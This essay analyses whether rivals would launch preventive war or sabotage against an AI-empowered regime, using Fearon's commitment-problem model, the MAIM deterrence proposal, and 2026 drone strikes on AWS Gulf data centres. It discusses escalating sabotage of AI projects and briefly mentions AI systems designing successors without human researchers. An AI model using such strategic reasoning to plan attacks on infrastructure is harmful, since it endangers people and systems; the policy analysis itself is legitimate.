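A rival that could tolerate an automated regime today might still start a preventive war because it expects the regime to have far more machines next year. James Fearon explained in 1995 why two sensible governments might fight such a war even though a deal would leave both better off.

### Why a growing regime can't promise restraint

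War is expensive, so there is always some way to divide what the two sides want that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the difficulty is often making such a deal last. Suppose a ruler with a small drone army promises to leave a neighbour's shipping alone. Three years later his army is ten times as large, and no court can hold him to his promise. The neighbour would then have to give way or fight a war it would lose. A neighbour that foresees this may prefer to fight while his army is still small.

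Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can arise even if both sides judge each other's strength correctly, the ruler isn't especially greedy, and the neighbour doesn't expect an invasion. Fearon argues that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. For example, control of so much oil after taking Kuwait in 1990 would have given Iraq a lot of bargaining power, even though it was never going to invade the United States.

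Fearon also discusses Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let Russia push harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised not to, but it would have had little reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, but doubts that the fear alone caused it.

### When does attacking now pay?

A two-period model shows how large the decline has to be. Suppose the regime and a rival both want something that yields 1 unit of benefit per period, such as control of a shipping route. If they fight, the winner keeps all of it forever. The rival's chance of winning is p1 now and p2 later, and a war reduces its payoff by c. It values a benefit next period at d times the same benefit now. With d = 0.9, the whole prize is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

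The rival attacks now if

p1/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d × max(0, p2/(1 − d) − c)

The left side is the value of a war now. The right side is the value of the best peace the regime can offer. Under that peace, the rival gets the entire prize in this period and, in later periods, only as much as it could win by fighting then. If a later war would be worth less than nothing to the rival, the regime concedes nothing in those periods.

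If c is 2 and p1 is 0.8, a war now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 to the rival. If p2 stays at 0.8, a later war is also worth 6. Peace is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the rival doesn't attack. If p2 falls to 0.1, the regime concedes nothing after the first period and peace is worth only 1, so the rival attacks.

p2 only has to fall below about 0.76. The threshold is so close to 0.8 partly because the model assumes the regime keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. The game theorist Robert Powell shows in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that, however the two sides bargain, fighting is certain at some point if power shifts by more than the total they save by not fighting. Powell accepts that this seems to require a very large shift, and notes that a country can often offset part of a decline by spending more on weapons. A rival with its own robot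 factories might manage that, but a neighbour with an ordinary army probably couldn't.

If the shift in power is slow enough, the rival may never have reason to attack. Suppose its chance of winning falls by only four percentage points per period. In the second period a war is worth 0.76 × 10 − 2 = 5.6, so waiting can be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 5.6 = 6.04, slightly more than attacking now. The same is true in every later period, so the rival never has a good moment to attack, even though it ends up too weak to win. A ruler who understood this would build machines slowly and make generous concessions until he was safe. But rivals would have to believe that he was really building slowly, and a sudden jump in AI could make the shift faster than he intended.

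### How MAIM would work

A rival could also try to stop the regime's growth without fighting a full war. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang described how states might stop one another's AI projects in this way. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

The argument starts with superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at almost every mental task. The only state with superintelligence might quickly invent weapons that could overcome its rivals' nuclear arsenals. The rivals couldn't trust that state not to use them, so they would watch its AI projects closely. They would worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers.

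A rival that saw this happening would sabotage the project. It might begin by secretly spoiling a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks and eventually fire missiles at data centres or power stations. Since every state would expect this response, none would try to become dominant.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM threatens to wreck an AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. MAIM is therefore a form of deterrence by denial. They think the threat is realistic because the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and because most AI companies have poor security. To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to tell one another in advance which steps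 would provoke which kind of sabotage, and to accept inspections. The original proposal also recommended building data centres far from cities.

Sabotage is most useful when war is expensive. If c is 6 in the model above, a war now is worth 2 to the rival, while accepting the regime's rise to p2 = 0.1 is worth 1. Suppose sabotage costs the rival 0.2 and has a 75% chance of keeping p2 at 0.8. If the regime still offers the same concessions, sabotage is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.75 × 2 − 0.2 = 2.15, more than either alternative. But the rival would have to repeat the sabotage, because the regime could start growing again.

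### What changes when someone has already seized the state

MAIM is meant to stop an AI project before it makes anyone dominant. After an AI-enabled coup, the ruler already has AI good enough to hold his country. Destroying the computers that train his next model would slow the growth of his power but would not disarm him. Drones that run on onboard software, as some Ukrainian ones do, would keep flying. If a central system directs the drones instead, an attack on its data centre would do more immediate harm.

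A ruler who relies on imported drones and free models from the internet may have no AI project to sabotage. His rivals would do better to stop the imports or bomb the workshops where he assembles the machines.

Sabotage would also be harder to keep limited against an automated regime. A government with human soldiers and police still has them if it loses a training run, but an automated regime might use the same data centre to train new models, direct its drones and run the electricity grid. Even if an outside power intended only to delay one project, the ruler could easily believe that it was trying to overthrow him and respond with all the force he had.

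### Would rivals see the danger in time?

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 AI Frontiers essay by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that governments can't observe AI progress well enough for MAIM to work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and is much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model built far more cheaply than its American competitors' models, and senior officials in Washington said they were surprised. A government might also make the opposite mistake and bomb an ordinary cloud service that it suspected was a superintelligence project.

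Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM, and that inspections would give states better information. That answer is reasonable for the United States and China, but it helps less with a ruler who has just seized power, because he would expect inspectors to tell his enemies where to aim.

A related objection is that nobody knows what should trigger an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list unclear red lines among several ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a clear enough line, and that vague threats can also work. For example, American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive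 it would have to be.

A recursion might have no obvious starting date, though. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages of one may already be visible, because AI coding agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering. No government has openly attacked a laboratory in response. A coup would be much easier to recognise than a gradual change in how laboratories work. Governments could announce beforehand that they would act if an illegitimate ruler took control of a major AI project, though they would still have to agree on who was illegitimate.

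### Could an attacker reach enough of the computers?

In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM's threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress instead that the most advanced projects depend on enormous sites that a rival can find.

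Both points can be true, because training a more powerful model may need a few huge data centres, while existing models can run across many ordinary ones. An attacker might therefore delay the regime's next model but fail to switch off the AI it already has. A small country might have only two or three large data centres of any kind, and a well-armed neighbour could hit all of them in one night. If plotters seized the United States, rivals would face the hundreds of targets that Mazarr describes.

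The ruler could also spread his computers out, bury them or surround them with air defences. Hendrycks and Khoja say this would take time and money away from improving his AI. They also want states to avoid protecting projects in ways that rivals would find alarming. A ruler with automated forces would probably ignore that advice, since he would be protecting his army's command system as well as his research.

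Another objection is that the threat might not deter anyone. Critics at RAND, including Mazarr, pointed out that a state that gives in to MAIM loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well carry on and hope to finish first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the project and push it towards less dangerous methods. This reply is weaker for a ruler who believes that better AI is his only protection against being overthrown, because he may accept a slower project but is unlikely to abandon it.

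### Could sabotage start the war it was meant to prevent?

If each side expects the other to attack its computers, both have a reason to attack first. Mazarr warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which governments study each other obsessively and panic over ambiguous evidence.

Fearon's paper shows when such a situation becomes hopeless. If one side's chance of winning is pf when it attacks first and ps when it attacks second, no peaceful division can last if

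pf − ps > cA + cB

where cA and cB are the two sides' costs of war as shares of the prize. Suppose the regime would win 70% of the time by striking first but only 30% after losing its main data centres. If war costs each side 15% of the prize, the advantage of going first is 0.4 and the combined cost is 0.3, so at least one side will always be tempted to attack. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare, and that an advantage to the attacker more often makes other disputes harder to settle. The regime could reduce the temptation by keeping spare computers and drones that would survive a surprise attack.

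Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the situation would be dangerous but say that MAIM makes it less so. They argue that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it had no way to disrupt a rival's project, and that gradual sabotage gives it another option. This is the best argument for MAIM, but it assumes that the victim can tell sabotage meant as a warning from sabotage that begins an invasion.

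Several researchers proposed alternatives in 2026. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, while each keeps up technologically and makes its own society harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. A country facing an automated regime could do the same. In the two-period model, it would be trying to keep p2 from falling so far that it had to choose between an early war and a bad peace.

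### What happened when Iran attacked data centres

Iran attacked American-owned data centres in the Gulf at the start of the 2026 war, though not to stop an AI project. According to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), it sent swarms of drones the day after the first American and Israeli strikes. The drones damaged facilities in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies.

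AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that are meant to back one another up. In Bahrain the attacks damaged several zones and took the whole region offline (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). AWS did not announce until 15 September, about six months after the strikes, that it could not recover the data in one of its three zones in the Emirates. It gave no date for a recovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

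So drones can put a data centre out of use for at least half a year, though a ruler might recover sooner. Amazon could serve its customers from other countries and had little reason to hurry back to a place that Iran might hit again, while a ruler whose police depended on the building would repair it as fast as he could. But Amazon had committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026, and a regime under sanctions might not be able to buy replacement chips at any price.

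*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the strikes permanently destroyed some customers' data. According to AWS, the data lost in the Emirates had been kept only in the ruined zone. Copies elsewhere were still usable, and Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) describes customers moving their work to other regions. Copies in the same region were less safe, because backup zones are of limited use when an attacker damages several sites at once, as CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out.

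A ruler who learned from this would keep copies of his AI models in distant provinces or in a patron's country. A model's files are easy to copy, while the machines that run it are large and expensive. If his data centres were attacked, he would therefore lose computing power, perhaps for months, but probably not the AI itself.

The strikes may have had more effect on future data centres than on the war. The Emirates had planned a 5-gigawatt complex. OpenAI was to be the first tenant and eventually take a fifth of it, but in mid-September it still had not signed a lease. If the attacks were the reason, fear of further attacks can be enough to slow an AI project, as MAIM's supporters would expect. But large property deals stall for many reasons, and OpenAI did not comment. According to Tom's Hardware, the Emirates were also considering underground data centres, despite the difficulties that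 Hendrycks and Khoja describe.

Iran was also much weaker than the United States. An automated regime could threaten its enemies' data centres in the same way, especially those in neighbouring countries with poor air defences. The loss of some Amazon buildings did not make the United States stop fighting, so the ruler should not expect such attacks to end a war, though the threat of them might make a government more cautious about starting one.

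### Why rivals might wait

Estimates of the risk of war vary widely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that would make a preventive attack tempting. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

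Governments may wait because they don't know how strong the regime will become. Rendall and colleagues expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Mazarr expects AI to improve unevenly and in small steps. Most reports he has seen suggest that Chinese experts don't foresee a sudden, decisive American advantage. If he is right, the regime's rivals may decline so slowly that they never have a good moment to attack. They may also hope that the ruler will die or lose control of his machines, which would improve their chances.

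But an uncertain rival may still do better to attack. In the two-period model, a rival might see a one in ten chance that p2 will fall to 0.1 and a nine in ten chance that it will stay at 0.8. If a war costs 2, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 6 = 5.86, slightly less than the 6 the rival can get by attacking, so even this small risk of a large decline is enough to start a war. If a war costs 5, attacking is worth 3 and waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 3.43, so the rival waits. Governments would therefore be most likely to act on suspicion alone against a regime that looked easy to defeat.

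Rivals might also hope for a deal. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Similarly, when one of Europe's great powers gained territory, it used to let the others gain some as well. An automated ruler could share his best AI models, or move half his computers to a country where his rivals could switch them off. But each concession would leave him weaker when the next demand came. Fearon thinks Finland refused the Soviet offer of 1939 partly for that reason.

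A patron could help by lending the ruler resources to offer the rival. When p2 falls to 0.1 in the model, the rival wants 6 to stay out of a war, but the regime has only 1 to give this period. Powell notes that borrowing or foreign aid eases the problem because it raises the amount a state can hand over immediately. A deal also may not have to last forever. Patell and Guest point out that rivals who expect to catch up need to trust a promise only until they do.

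Fear of retaliation is probably the strongest reason to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a simple formula for a nuclear standoff. A first strike pays only if the value of winning is greater than

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of making the attempt. With I = 2 and D = 100, a strike with a 90% chance of success pays if the prize is worth more than about 13. At a 50% chance, the prize has to be worth more than 104. A ruler could therefore protect himself by hiding enough missiles to make attackers doubt that they could destroy them all.

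The same paper argues that a race for AGI has no such safeguard, because the winner would dominate so completely that the loser could not retaliate. A government that believed this would not feel safe waiting. But the claim depends on AI that can disarm a nuclear power, which Fearon thinks even a very advanced system would struggle to do. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

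If plotters seized the leading AI state, their new regime might be more likely than its rivals to attack early. The RAND study found that a preventive attack was more likely when a state wanted to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when its rivals wanted to prevent one. The new ruler might bomb the data centres of the country in second place before it could catch up, and he would have no voters or generals to dissuade him.
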